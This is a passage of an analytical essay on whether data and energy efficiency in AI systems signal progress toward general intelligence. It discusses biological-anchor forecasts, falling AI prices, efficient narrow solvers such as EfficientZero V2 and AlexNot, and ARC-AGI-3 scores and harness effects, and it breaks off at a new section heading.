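On the first measure, the Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft was about 50 times less efficient than an albatross. The Vickers Vimy that carried two men nonstop across the Atlantic in 1919 was about 13 times less efficient, and the 747, which carried hundreds of people between continents, was still 2 to 8 times less efficient. So the efficiency gap would have been a poor guide to when people would fly across an ocean, or to what else aircraft would be able to do.

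The choice of measure matters as much for flight as it does for brains. A 747 is three times as efficient as a butterfly if the measure counts mass, but less efficient by a factor of more than 100 million if it doesn't. In 2022 AI Impacts added the Airbus Zephyr S, a light solar-powered drone, which scores 50 times as high as the albatross when mass counts. But the Zephyr's score leaves out the sunlight it collects in flight, and the albatross's leaves out the energy it takes from the wind, so the difference isn't evidence that engineers have built an aircraft 50 times as efficient as a bird.

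Where the energy supply is fixed, though, efficiency decides what is possible. A cyclist can sustain only a few hundred watts, so nobody could pedal an aircraft across the English Channel until 1979. The Gossamer Albatross, which made that flight 60 years after the Vimy crossed the Atlantic, was roughly twice as efficient as the Vimy. A robot that has to carry its own battery faces a similar limit, as does a car with a small computer. For a model in a data centre, the limit is what someone is willing to pay. The analogy with aircraft can't show that wasteful learning will lead to general intelligence, because everyone could tell whether an aircraft had flown, but people don't agree on what would count as general intelligence.

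### Forecasts that start from the brain

Forecasters have also used estimates of how much computing the brain does to predict when general intelligence will arrive. The most detailed attempt is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, a 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy. TAI, or transformative AI, is AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra estimated how much computing it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods, using several facts about biology as anchors.

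The lowest anchor is a human lifetime. A brain that does 10¹⁵ operations per second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, performs 10²⁴ operations. The highest is evolution, meaning all the computing done by nervous systems since the first ones appeared, or about 10⁴¹ operations. Cotra gave most weight to estimates in between. For these, she assumed a network that does about as much computing per second as a brain, and extrapolated from the behaviour of existing networks to estimate how much training it would need. She then projected how quickly computing would get cheaper, how quickly better algorithms would reduce the amount required, and how much companies would spend. Her median date was around 2050.

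In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (December 2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, attacked the practice of forecasting general intelligence from estimates of the brain's computation. He parodied it with a forecast that general intelligence would arrive once engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts, the power a brain runs on. The forecast is absurd because brains and machines use power so differently that the brain's figure has no bearing on what a machine needs. Yudkowsky thought the same was true of operations, since the amount of computing a system needs depends on its algorithm and falls whenever somebody has a better idea. He also pointed to earlier failures, such as the roboticist Hans Moravec's use of a similar estimate in 1988 to predict that supercomputers would reach human level by about 2010.

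Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI, replied that the anchors were more useful as rough bounds than as predictions of a date. If a certain amount of computing would be enough even with unimaginative methods, general intelligence will probably arrive by the time that much computing is affordable, or soon after.

Yudkowsky's objection seems decisive against comparisons based on watts. It is only partly right about comparisons based on computing, because models improved steadily as developers trained them with more computing. Nobody has found a similar effect for electricity itself. A developer who swaps a chip for one that draws half the power gets the same model.

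The lifetime anchor has failed as a prediction. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* puts frontier training runs in 2026 at about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, after growth of around 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, developers passed the anchor's 10²⁴ operations in about 2022. They have since exceeded it 300-fold, but no change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution has followed. Cotra had expected this anchor to be too low and gave it little weight. The evolution anchor is still more than 10¹⁴ times larger than any training run, but systems trained on far less have proved famous theorems, so that much computation doesn't look necessary.

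It is too early to judge the median date, but opinion has moved toward earlier dates. By 2022 Cotra had moved her own median to about 2040, and Patel now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. Yudkowsky had also thought 2050 was too late. If Patel is right, the anchors' forecast will have been two decades too late, the opposite of Moravec's mistake. That is roughly what one would expect from a method that depends on guessing how quickly algorithms improve. Cotra had assumed that better algorithms would halve the computing needed every two to three years.

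### Falling prices and unknown energy

Prices suggest that algorithms have improved faster than that, at least for running models. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's tracking of the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost 30 cents a question with OpenAI's best-value model. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

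jyn (2026), in *tokens too cheap to meter*, reads Epoch AI's data on hardware as showing that chips' energy efficiency doubles about every two years, or improves 1.4-fold a year. If chips improve 1.4-fold and prices fall 13-fold, a factor of about 9 must come from something else.

Some of the fall in AI prices comes from smaller models and better software, which reduce the chip time needed for an answer. This saves both energy and money, so to this extent price is a good guide to energy use. But the price also depends on what a company pays for chips and how much profit it takes. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a newly reached score falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies briefly charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. If a company cuts its profit margin, the price drops but the server uses the same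 amount of electricity. A reader of their article added that investors are covering AI companies' losses, so part of the decline may be due to a subsidy. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a slower decline, of 5 to 10 times a year, and attributed it to market forces, hardware and algorithms.

Electricity is also a small part of the cost. Epoch AI puts Grok 4's total cost at $490 million and the price of electricity at 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, so the 310 GWh cost between $25 million and $62 million, or 5 to 13% of the total. A company trying to cut costs will look first at chips. It might even choose cheaper chips that use more power, which would lower the price of an answer but raise its energy use.

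The rate of decline also varies between tasks, from 7–10-fold a year on game-based puzzles to 16–19-fold in mathematics. No developer publishes the energy used per benchmark score, so the equivalent trend for energy is unknown.

How long an energy gap would last depends heavily on which of these rates applies. If Carlsmith's highest figure is right, the brain is 3,500 times more efficient than a chip. Closing that gap through chips alone would take about 24 years if their efficiency doubled every two years. If better software reduced the energy needed for the same work as quickly as prices have fallen, the gap would close in just over three years. By Carlsmith's lowest figure, chips are already more efficient than the brain.

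## Whether systems that are efficient at one task become more general

If engineers closed the data gap or the energy gap on some task, they might have come closer to general intelligence or only built a better tool for that task. Researchers have already built many systems that use very little data, money or power on one kind of problem, so we can check what else those systems could do.

### Two hours of Atari

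Atari 100k allows a program about two hours of play on each of its 26 games. In that time the program sees 400,000 frames and makes 100,000 decisions, because it holds each action for four frames. *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) set a record under these rules. Knoche later imagined enlarging its program until it could drive a car.

EfficientZero V2 learns a model of each game and uses it to plan, with four neural networks. The first condenses the screen into a list of numbers called a state. The second takes a state and a possible action, and predicts the next state and any points scored. The third suggests promising actions, and the fourth estimates how many points a state will eventually lead to. Before each move, the program samples some actions, simulates what each would lead to, and drops the less promising ones until one is left. It plays that action and trains the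 third network to suggest it more readily, so later searches start from better suggestions.

The design lets the program learn a lot from little play. Points are rare in many games, but every frame shows the result of an action, so the program also learns by comparing the state it predicted with the one that followed. Old recordings are less useful because the program played badly when they were made, so it re-estimates the value of each old situation by simulating how it would now continue from there.

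EfficientZero V2 had a mean score of 2.43 and a median of 1.29 across the 26 games, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a practised human scores 1. It beat the human score in 15 games. The individual game scores that Wang and colleagues list give a slightly different mean, about 2.7. Two-thirds of the total comes from five games, including Breakout, where the program scored almost 14 times as high as the human. The other 21 games average about 1.1.

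EfficientZero V2 also does extremely badly at some games. In Private Eye, a detective game in which points are rare, it scored 99.8, while the human scored 69,571. In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road and scores only by reaching the other side. EfficientZero V2 scored 0, the same as random play, although its less efficient predecessor had scored 21.8 with a lower average across games. A program that never scores during training can't learn to predict what earns points, and planning doesn't help if it rates every plan as equally worthless.

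### One recipe, many fresh starts

Wang and colleagues also tested their method on simulated robot bodies that had to balance, reach and walk. Across all 66 tasks, it beat DreamerV3 on 50. DreamerV3, from Google DeepMind, also practises inside a learned model. Wang and colleagues call DreamerV3 "a universal algorithm".

"Universal" here means that one recipe can be used to learn many different tasks, not that one trained agent can do them all. Researchers start with an untrained network for each task. Learning all 26 Atari games this way would take about 52 hours of play, and the last game would take as long as the first. Pong and Breakout both involve hitting a ball with a paddle, but nothing a network learns in Pong is used to learn Breakout.

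Some programs learn many tasks with a single network. Wang and colleagues say that another competitor, TD-MPC2, excels at this. That gives it breadth, but Atari 100k couldn't show whether it also transfers what it learns from one task to another, because the rules give every game the same two hours of play.

A defender of the inference could instead point to the history of these algorithms, in which eight years of research on narrow tasks led to methods that work on a much wider range of tasks. AlphaGo played only Go, AlphaZero added chess and shogi, and MuZero learned such games without being told the rules. EfficientZero cut the experience needed to learn Atari games to two hours, and its second version extended the method to robot control.

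This is good evidence that narrow research can produce general methods, but efficiency alone did not make the program more general. The first EfficientZero could not handle robot joints, which can move by any amount, because its search was built for a short list of button presses. Wang and colleagues had to design a new way of sampling actions. They also found that their program's lead over other methods shrinks as all of them get more data.

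### A network with seven million weights

ARC-AGI puzzles seem to be a better test of generality, because each has a different hidden rule. The solver sees two or three pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and must make the same change to a new grid. In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) trained the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with only 7 million weights, to solve these puzzles.

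The network works with the puzzle, its current answer and a scratchpad, all represented as numbers. It revises the scratchpad six times, then uses the scratchpad to revise the answer. Three such rounds make up one improvement step, and the network takes up to 16 steps. During training it gets feedback after every step, so it learns to improve its current answer, even a very bad one.

It solved 44.6% of the public test puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% of those in ARC-AGI-2, where puzzles often combine several rules. DeepSeek-R1, a language model with almost 100,000 times as many weights, managed 15.8% and 1.3%. (The best language models have since gone far beyond all of these scores.)

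Outside ARC, Jolicoeur-Martineau tested the design on very hard Sudokus and on large mazes, training a new network for each kind of puzzle from 1,000 examples. A version with the attention mechanism that language models use solved 74.7% of the Sudokus and 85.3% of the mazes. Replacing attention with a layer that has a separate weight for every pair of cells raised the Sudoku score to 87.4%, but the new version solved none of the mazes. A Sudoku has 81 cells and so about 6,600 pairs, while a 30-by-30 maze has 900 cells and 810,000 pairs, which is probably too many weights to learn from 1,000 mazes.

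The network is also less efficient than its size suggests. Training used 1,000 altered copies of each ARC example, made by recolouring, rotating or shifting the grids. The network also learns a separate list of numbers for each altered form of each puzzle, so it has to train on a new puzzle before attempting it. Mithil Vakde (mvakde) objects in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* that these lists contain over 100 million further weights that the figure of 7 million excludes. Training took about three days on four H100 chips, which at 700 watts each would use up to 200 kilowatt-hours, as much as a brain uses in nearly 14 months.

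### Forty-four per cent for 67 cents

Vakde matched that ARC-AGI-1 score with less than 1/200 of the energy by training an ordinary transformer for an hour and a half on one gaming graphics card. Even at the card's maximum power of 575 watts, the run would have used less than 0.9 kilowatt-hours.

The model reads a puzzle as a series of coloured cells and predicts the output grid. Much of its success depends on how it represents the puzzle. It encodes each cell's position in the grid as well as its place in the series, and it learns a label for each puzzle that in effect stands for the puzzle's hidden rule. Without either the grid positions or the labels, the score drops to 24%.

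When Vakde trained the model on each puzzle separately, the score fell to 20%. *ARC Prize 2025* reports the same score for CompressARC, a program with 76,000 weights that starts from nothing on every puzzle and uses no other data. More than half of Vakde's score therefore depends on learning from the other puzzles, which makes this the best evidence of transfer among the cheap solvers. But the transfer is between closely related puzzles, since Vakde says that the training puzzles contain every concept needed for the test puzzles. The model scored 7% on ARC-AGI-2, and Vakde reports no tests outside ARC.

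According to Mithil Vakde's home page, a solution to sample efficiency "should directly lead to superintelligence". Vakde's 67-cent model is weak evidence for this. The previous model, described in mvakde's *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI*, scored 27.5% for $2. The newer one improved on it mostly through well-known training techniques, more varied puzzles and a deeper network. *ARC Prize 2025* attributes the remaining efficiency gap on these puzzles to missing scientific ideas, but here the score rose and the cost fell by two-thirds without new ones.

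Vakde uses the ARC puzzles to find out how far current methods can go before new ones are needed, and doesn't claim that solving them would produce general intelligence. On that reading, the important result would be a new way of learning that also works on other tasks, and a cheap score on ARC would be at most a sign that somebody had found one.

### A solver without a neural network

In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), Case and Danger used no neural networks. Their program, AlexNot, looks for a short computer program that turns each "before" grid into its "after" grid. A program that stored the grids would be long, so a short one that makes few errors has probably captured the rule. AlexNot improves a population of candidate programs by evolutionary search. Hand-written pattern-matchers guide the search, using basic concepts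 such as movement and counting.

AlexNot solved 13.33% of the ARC-AGI-2 public evaluation set, taking 30 seconds on an ordinary processor and costing $0.000035 per puzzle. NVARC, the neural network that won the 2025 competition, scored 24% on a private set at 20 cents per puzzle and relied heavily on artificial training puzzles. Case and Danger combined the two systems and scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. The two systems apparently solve partly different puzzles.

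They then built a variant, AlexNot-ODE, that takes a few noisy measurements over time and looks for a differential equation instead of a grid rule. A differential equation describes how fast something changes. For example, one can describe how a cup of coffee loses heat faster the hotter it is compared with the room. AlexNot-ODE rediscovered known equations from physics, the life sciences and business.

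No other efficient puzzle solver discussed here has been shown to work so far from its original task. The idea that the shortest accurate description is probably the right one applies to both grids and physics. But Case and Danger had to build the second program themselves, and nothing AlexNot worked out about grids helps with finding equations. Rediscovering a known equation is also easier than discovering a new one, because the designers of the search already know what kind of answer it must be able to express.

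Case and Danger call AlexNot a proof of concept and don't want the field to abandon neural networks. They also describe the original ARC-AGI as a test for the bare minimum of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems efficiently, and not as a way to tell whether general intelligence has been achieved.

### Efficiency inherited from pretraining

The small-budget entries for the 2026 contest, which had to play the unfamiliar mini-games of ARC-AGI-3, took the opposite approach. The three open-source programs that led at the end of June all rely on pretrained models that anyone can download (ARC Prize, 2026).

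The winner, The Duck, comes from the company Tufa Labs and uses Qwen 3.6, a model with 27 billion weights. Its software turns the state of the game into Python variables. The model repeatedly writes and runs short pieces of code to examine the board, takes an action and checks the result. The software deletes the oldest messages so that the rest fit in the model's context window. The second- and third-place entries give pictures of the board to Gemma 4, which has 31 billion weights, and prompt it for the next action.

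Tufa Labs credits its gains to better base models and to the model's ability to use images. The team's handmade tools for the games lowered the score. The third entry's creator had built a system for generating and comparing several possible moves, but the best run used none of it. That creator also found that results on the public games did not reliably predict results on the leaderboard, so performance on a few games can be a poor guide even to other games of the same kind.

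If The Duck's software were built around an untrained network of the same size, the system couldn't write working Python, so it would learn nothing from the games. In that sense, nearly all of The Duck's efficiency comes from pretraining, which suggests how much these entries inherited.

That inheritance takes a lot of energy to produce. Suppose developers trained a 27-billion-weight model on 15 trillion tokens, as many as Meta used for Llama 3. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, for a total of 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations. A 700-watt chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would use about 470 megawatt-hours, even if it ran at full speed and we ignored cooling. That is more than 500,000 times the energy of Vakde's whole run. But Vakde's run produced only the ability to solve grid puzzles, while the pretraining also lets the model write software, translate and answer questions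 about history, so it would be unfair to attribute all of that energy to one set of games.

In these entries, the models had broad abilities before they became efficient at the narrow task. A model that had learned to read images and write code for many purposes could apply both skills to games it had never seen. By contrast, the Tiny Recursive Model and Vakde's transformer became efficient at puzzles first, and no one has shown that they can do anything else.

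Some of the inherited skill may be narrower than it looks. Vakde suspects that laboratories train their models on many artificial ARC puzzles, and cites as evidence that models without the later stages of training stayed below 10% on ARC-AGI-2 while finished models improved steadily. *ARC Prize 2025* also reports new forms of contamination, in which knowledge of a benchmark gets into a model's training. The organisers of ARC-AGI-3 reduce this problem by keeping the test games hidden, but a laboratory could still train a model on many similar games.

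### Chips that use less power

The same question arises for energy efficiency. *NeuroBench* (Yik, Van den Berghe and colleagues, 2023) presents standard tests for brain-inspired hardware and software. In one, a chip classifies a one-second recording as coming from an airport, a street, a bus or a park. The brain-inspired Xylo chip got 79.9% right, and an Arduino, a cheap general-purpose board, got 79.6%. Excluding the energy each used while idle, Xylo used 33 times less energy per recording but took nearly twice as long.

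Another test is to find the largest set of points in a network with no two directly linked. Intel's brain-inspired Loihi 2 chip used about 37 times less power than an ordinary processor. When both had a hundredth of a second or less, Loihi 2 could also find workable answers to problems four times as large. But with ten seconds or more, the ordinary processor found better answers, a change that the power ratio doesn't capture.

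As in Perrier's example of one network run on three chips, neither test involves learning anything new.

One NeuroBench comparison tests whether an efficient network still performs well when the task changes. Two networks had to predict a jagged, irregular curve. An echo state network, whose internal connections are random and never change, was almost as accurate as a conventional network called an LSTM and used about 14 times fewer operations. Yik and colleagues then retrained both networks on other curves from the same family without changing their settings. The LSTM made smaller errors on nearly all the harder curves. The researchers suspect this is because the LSTM stores the 50 previous points, while the echo state network takes in only one. If so, the echo state network achieved its efficiency by leaving out earlier points that it needed for the harder curves.

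NeuroBench also has a test of continual learning. A program first learns 100 spoken words in five languages. It then learns ten new words in each of ten more languages, one language at a time, from five recordings per word, and has to recognise all the old words as well as the new ones. This is much closer to what a general learner would have to do. But the test belongs to the half of NeuroBench that evaluates software independently of any chip, and the energy measurements come from different tasks, so the results can't show whether a chip that uses less energy also learns new words from fewer recordings.

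### A win at Mastermind

Companies have an incentive to present a narrow win as something larger. According to Axios' *The road map to AI's next level could be nature* (2024), the company Verses AI said the machine-learning methods behind ChatGPT would never lead to artificial general intelligence. That December, VERSES (2024) announced that its product Genius had beaten OpenAI's o1-preview at Mastermind, a game in which the player works out a hidden code of four coloured pegs. Genius broke all 100 codes and o1-preview broke 71. Genius was also 140 times faster and, by the company's estimate, 5,260 times cheaper.

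The company took this as evidence of "inherent limitations" in language-based models, and said that cybersecurity and financial forecasting need Genius's kind of reasoning. But with six colours there are only 1,296 possible codes, and in 1977 the computer scientist Donald Knuth published a procedure that breaks any of them in at most five guesses. Genius needed 5.6 on average, according to VERSES's *Genius Outperforms OpenAI Model in Code-Breaking Challenge, Mastermind*. Knuth's procedure learns nothing and can only break these codes, yet it would also beat o1-preview by an enormous ratio. A language model that can write and run code, as The Duck does, could program such a procedure itself.

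The Mastermind announcement did not mention general intelligence, but VERSES did claim progress toward it with AXIOM, a game-playing program that models a scene as a collection of objects and acts partly to reduce its uncertainty about them. In June 2025, VERSES (2025) reported that AXIOM had beaten DreamerV3 on ten simple arcade games, with an average score of 77 against 48, and had learned in 3,175 steps compared with DreamerV3's 24,207. An outside firm confirmed that AXIOM outperformed programs like DreamerV3. Ten days later, in another release, VERSES (2025) quoted its chief executive as saying that the approach was "bringing us closer to truly human-level AI".

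AXIOM's results are more interesting than the Mastermind win because it learned the games, and from little data. Chollet told *Wired* that the work was very original and that its general goals matched the problems he considers most important for reaching general intelligence. But he was praising a direction of research, and a score on ten arcade games doesn't measure how close AXIOM is to general intelligence. VERSES also developed the benchmark itself, according to its June 2025 newsletter. A program designed around objects should do well in games made of a few moving objects, just as EMPA did well in games that fitted its built-in vocabulary. To support the larger claim, AXIOM would have to keep its advantage on tasks its designers did not choose, including some that are hard to describe as objects in motion.

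### What would support the inference

It would be fairly easy to test the inference directly. A researcher could train one agent on 25 Atari games and then measure how much play it needs to reach a fixed score on the 26th:

saving from transfer = play needed by an untrained agent ÷ play needed by the experienced agent

A result of 1 would mean that the earlier games had not helped. If the last game took 12 minutes instead of two hours, the saving would be tenfold. That wouldn't show that efficiency leads to generality, since a slow learner might benefit just as much from experience. To show that, the researcher would have to compare many learning methods and find that the ones that needed less data on the first games also saved more on later ones. The later tasks should include some that have little in common with Atari, and the designers should not know in advance what they are.

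Every method would have to start with the same knowledge, or the comparison would mainly reward the methods with the most built-in knowledge or pretraining. Correlation alone would not be enough either, as memory training in people showed. The strongest evidence would come from changing one method so that it learned a single task from less data, without adding any knowledge of that task, and then finding that it also learned unrelated tasks from less data without further redesign.

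EfficientZero V2 partly meets this standard. The same method learned efficiently in both Atari games and robot control, but only after its designers had changed the search, and it learned each task from scratch. A chip would meet the equivalent standard for energy if a change that cut its power use also cut the number of recordings it needed to learn a new word.

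## What followed when models matched people on ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation built ARC-AGI-3 to measure how far AI is from general intelligence by testing how efficiently it learns. When the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the leading models all scored below 1%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% and used about half as many moves as people. The foundation doesn't think AI closed nearly all of the gap to general intelligence in under six months, although the scores, taken literally, would imply that it did.

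### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

The foundation's earlier puzzles had also seemed too hard for AI for a while. People solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle in about 30 seconds on average. In the first public contest, in 2020, the best of 913 teams solved about 20% of the puzzles. Its program tried huge numbers of combinations of handwritten operations.

Making language models larger hardly helped. *ARC-AGI-3* attributes the later progress to methods that let a system adapt to each puzzle. In 2024, contest entrants reached 53.5% with programs that briefly trained a network on each puzzle's examples. That December, OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

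ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that take people about five minutes. The winner of that year's contest solved 24%. The 2026 winner scored 91.25%, according to Paktechstan's report of the ARC Prize results of 4 December, and ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 92.5% in July.

Some of this skill may have come from practice on similar puzzles. ARC files store each colour as a digit, and the foundation's prompt for Google's Gemini 3 didn't mention ARC or explain the digits. The model's reasoning still correctly identified 3 as green and 6 as magenta. *ARC-AGI-3* infers that the model knew ARC data well. It also suggests that laboratories, on purpose or not, have trained models on so many similar puzzles that the models have little left to work out. A laboratory can have a model invent and solve puzzles, check the answers automatically, and train on the reasoning that worked,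 repeating this millions of times.

Gemini 3's knowledge of the colour code is weak evidence for that larger suspicion. The public puzzles had been online since 2019, along with code and discussion, so a model could have learned the colour code just by reading. Gemini 3 had clearly seen the format before, but we can't infer from this how much it had practised.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the static puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player isn't told the rules or the goal. The games contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures, so knowing what a key or a ladder looks like doesn't help. The designers also checked that the games differed, and considered two games too similar if a single program that solved both was less than half as long as two separate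 solutions combined.

The foundation published 25 of the games, which are easier than the rest. It uses 55 hidden games to test commercial models and another 55 for its contest.

Almost 500 members of the public tried candidate games at a testing centre in San Francisco. The ARC Prize Foundation kept a game only if at least two of about ten testers finished it, so its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games is true of people collectively. The foundation's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the public games, which add up to 145 complete wins in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game finished it, while only two of twelve finished another.

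For each level that a model completes, the score is

(human moves ÷ model's moves)²

If people need 10 moves and the model needs 20, it scores (10/20)² = 25%. If it needs 100, it scores 1%. The foundation squares the ratio because it thought half marks were too generous for taking twice as many moves. A model that uses fewer moves than people can score slightly more than 100% on a level, but not on a whole game.

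Later levels count more toward the score. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. A model that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%, whereas one that finishes all five in twice as many moves as people scores only 25%. So the score combines how much of a game a model can solve with how efficiently it solves it.

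To save money, the foundation also stops a commercial model once it has used five times the human number of moves on a level. In the example above, the model that needed 100 moves would score zero, because the foundation would stop it at 50. The lowest possible score for a completed level is therefore 4%, and a total below 1% means that the model completed hardly any levels. We can't use such a total to calculate how many times more slowly than a person the model learns.

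The human baseline has changed since the preview. At first it was the second-best tester's action count on each level, but in at least one game an unlucky early choice could make that count impossible to match. The foundation now uses the median among testers who completed the level, so the baseline represents a typical successful player rather than all players. The foundation also raised the maximum score for a single level. Together, the two changes raised scores by about half a percentage point for both people and models.

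### A poor player that could prove theorems

At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.50%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 0.40%, GPT-5.4 with 0.20% and Grok 4.20 with 0.10%. The Decoder reported that the benchmark's creators saw such scores as evidence of how far AI remained from human-like adaptability. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% and 0.18% for the next models, both below Opus 4.6's score. A small network built for these games had scored 12.58% on three hidden games in a preview contest the previous summer, mostly by learning which actions changed the screen.

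In July GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, it was the first leading model to finish a whole game in the foundation's own tests, and the full run cost close to $20,000.

By then Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which mathematicians had been unable to settle for decades. According to the conjecture, in any network that stays connected when any one link is cut, one can choose loops that together pass along each link exactly twice. If 7.8% had been a fair measure of how close Sol was to general intelligence, this proof would have been very surprising. Either learning small games and proving theorems depend on rather different abilities, or the test had underestimated the model.

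### Two settings

OpenAI argued that the test had underestimated the model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that researchers watching Sol play noticed that it seemed to start afresh on every turn. The cause was the harness, the software that passed Sol the grids and carried out its moves.

Sol reasons in private before it replies, and the harness deleted this reasoning after each move. The model could still see its past moves and the short notes that went with them. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Each grid has 4,096 cells, and OpenAI says the grids made up most of the text, so Sol could see at most about the last 42 grids.

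OpenAI replaced this with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long record instead of cutting off its beginning. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48% on those games.

Much of the gap that the standard harness recorded came from a memory problem, and changing two API settings closed a good part of it without any change to Sol's weights. A person who forgot every thought after each key press would also do badly at an unfamiliar game, but few people would say that the result measured how well that person learns.

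Chollet accepted much of this. The Decoder reports that he called settings fair if every user can access them and nobody developed them for ARC-AGI-3. He acknowledged that comparisons between companies become less equal when each uses its own settings, but thought this acceptable if the settings and costs are clearly reported.

The foundation is much more suspicious of harnesses that people design for these particular games, because the designers' intelligence contributes to the score. It had commissioned one from researchers at Duke University, who worked with three of the public games. With that harness, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of another public game, but it still scored 0% on a game called BP35. The foundation concludes that success on games the designers have seen doesn't carry over to unseen ones. Its example is mixed evidence for this, since Opus 4.6 scored 97.1%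 on a game that was not one of the three the researchers had worked with.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues went further that July in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Their harness has a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together scored 99% on the public games, again with unchanged weights. This score somewhat overstates how well they did compared with people, because Fable replayed every game in which Opus had scored below 80 and the better score counted, while the human testers had one attempt each. Still, the result suggests that models released before Astra could already have played many of these games well with help keeping track of what they learned.

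### GPT-6 Astra

Before Astra, the best score on the hidden games was 30.2%, which ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports for 24 July. On 2 September, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, a harness that uses OpenAI's two settings. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports that, in a run with the adapter at maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human median on 96% of levels and an average of 51.7% fewer moves per level.

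OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported the 99.9% alongside a score of 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected that people were comparing the 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two models had used different harnesses. With the same standard harness, scores rose from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7%. That is still an eightfold improvement in under two months, so the headline is only partly right, because the harness accounts for only the rise from 62.7% to 99.9%.

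The Next Web also points out that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort with the standard harness. Remembering evidently helped it more than thinking longer. Oddly, in the standard runs Astra did better with no private reasoning (35.2%) than with a little (17.5%), possibly because a model without private reasoning writes its reasoning in its reply, and the standard harness keeps replies.

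Astra's notes partly show how it learned. It invented a shorthand for each game, in which a line such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" recorded the next steps of a plan. In a separate test with a harness that let it run code, it wrote programs for a maze game with guards. The first found routes, and later ones handled combat, tracked moving patrols and checked its predictions against the screen. These notes and programs resemble the models of objects, causes and goals that Lake and colleagues thought machines lacked, but Astra learned to build them by training on enormous amounts of data.

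The right harness depends on the comparison. The foundation keeps the standard harness because it treats every company's model alike, and because the foundation believes a future general intelligence should be able to cope with it. The adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with a person, since the human testers remembered their own thoughts from one move to the next.

### The results since September

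Other companies have caught up. The table combines ARC Prize's *Results* with the standard-harness scores in Paktechstan's report. For OpenAI's models, the ARC-AGI-2 column gives the best score in each family.

| Model (2026) | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | ARC-AGI-3, best listed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 92.5% | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 90.4% | 30.2% | 30.2% |
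| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 91.3% | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

Scores on ARC-AGI-2 were a poor guide to scores on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-5.6 and Fable 5.2 were 1.3 points apart on ARC-AGI-2's puzzles and 73 points apart on ARC-AGI-3's games, both with the standard harness. Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on the puzzles in November and only 2.55% on the games. Chollet designed both benchmarks to measure efficiency at learning something new, so one would expect their scores to agree more closely. Models may have practised heavily on puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-2, which would explain the difference. But the games also require exploration and a long memory, which the puzzles hardly test, and that could explain it too.

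The ranking also depends on the harness. Fable 5.2 leads with the standard harness but ranks behind GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon, at 99.1%, on the list of best scores.

The same question about practice arises for ARC-AGI-3. A laboratory could train on similar games, or on the hidden games themselves if they leaked. The foundation acknowledges a small risk of leaks, because it has to send the hidden games' grids to a company's servers each time it tests a model. Chollet would count either kind of training as prior knowledge, which counting moves can't detect.

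### What a game costs

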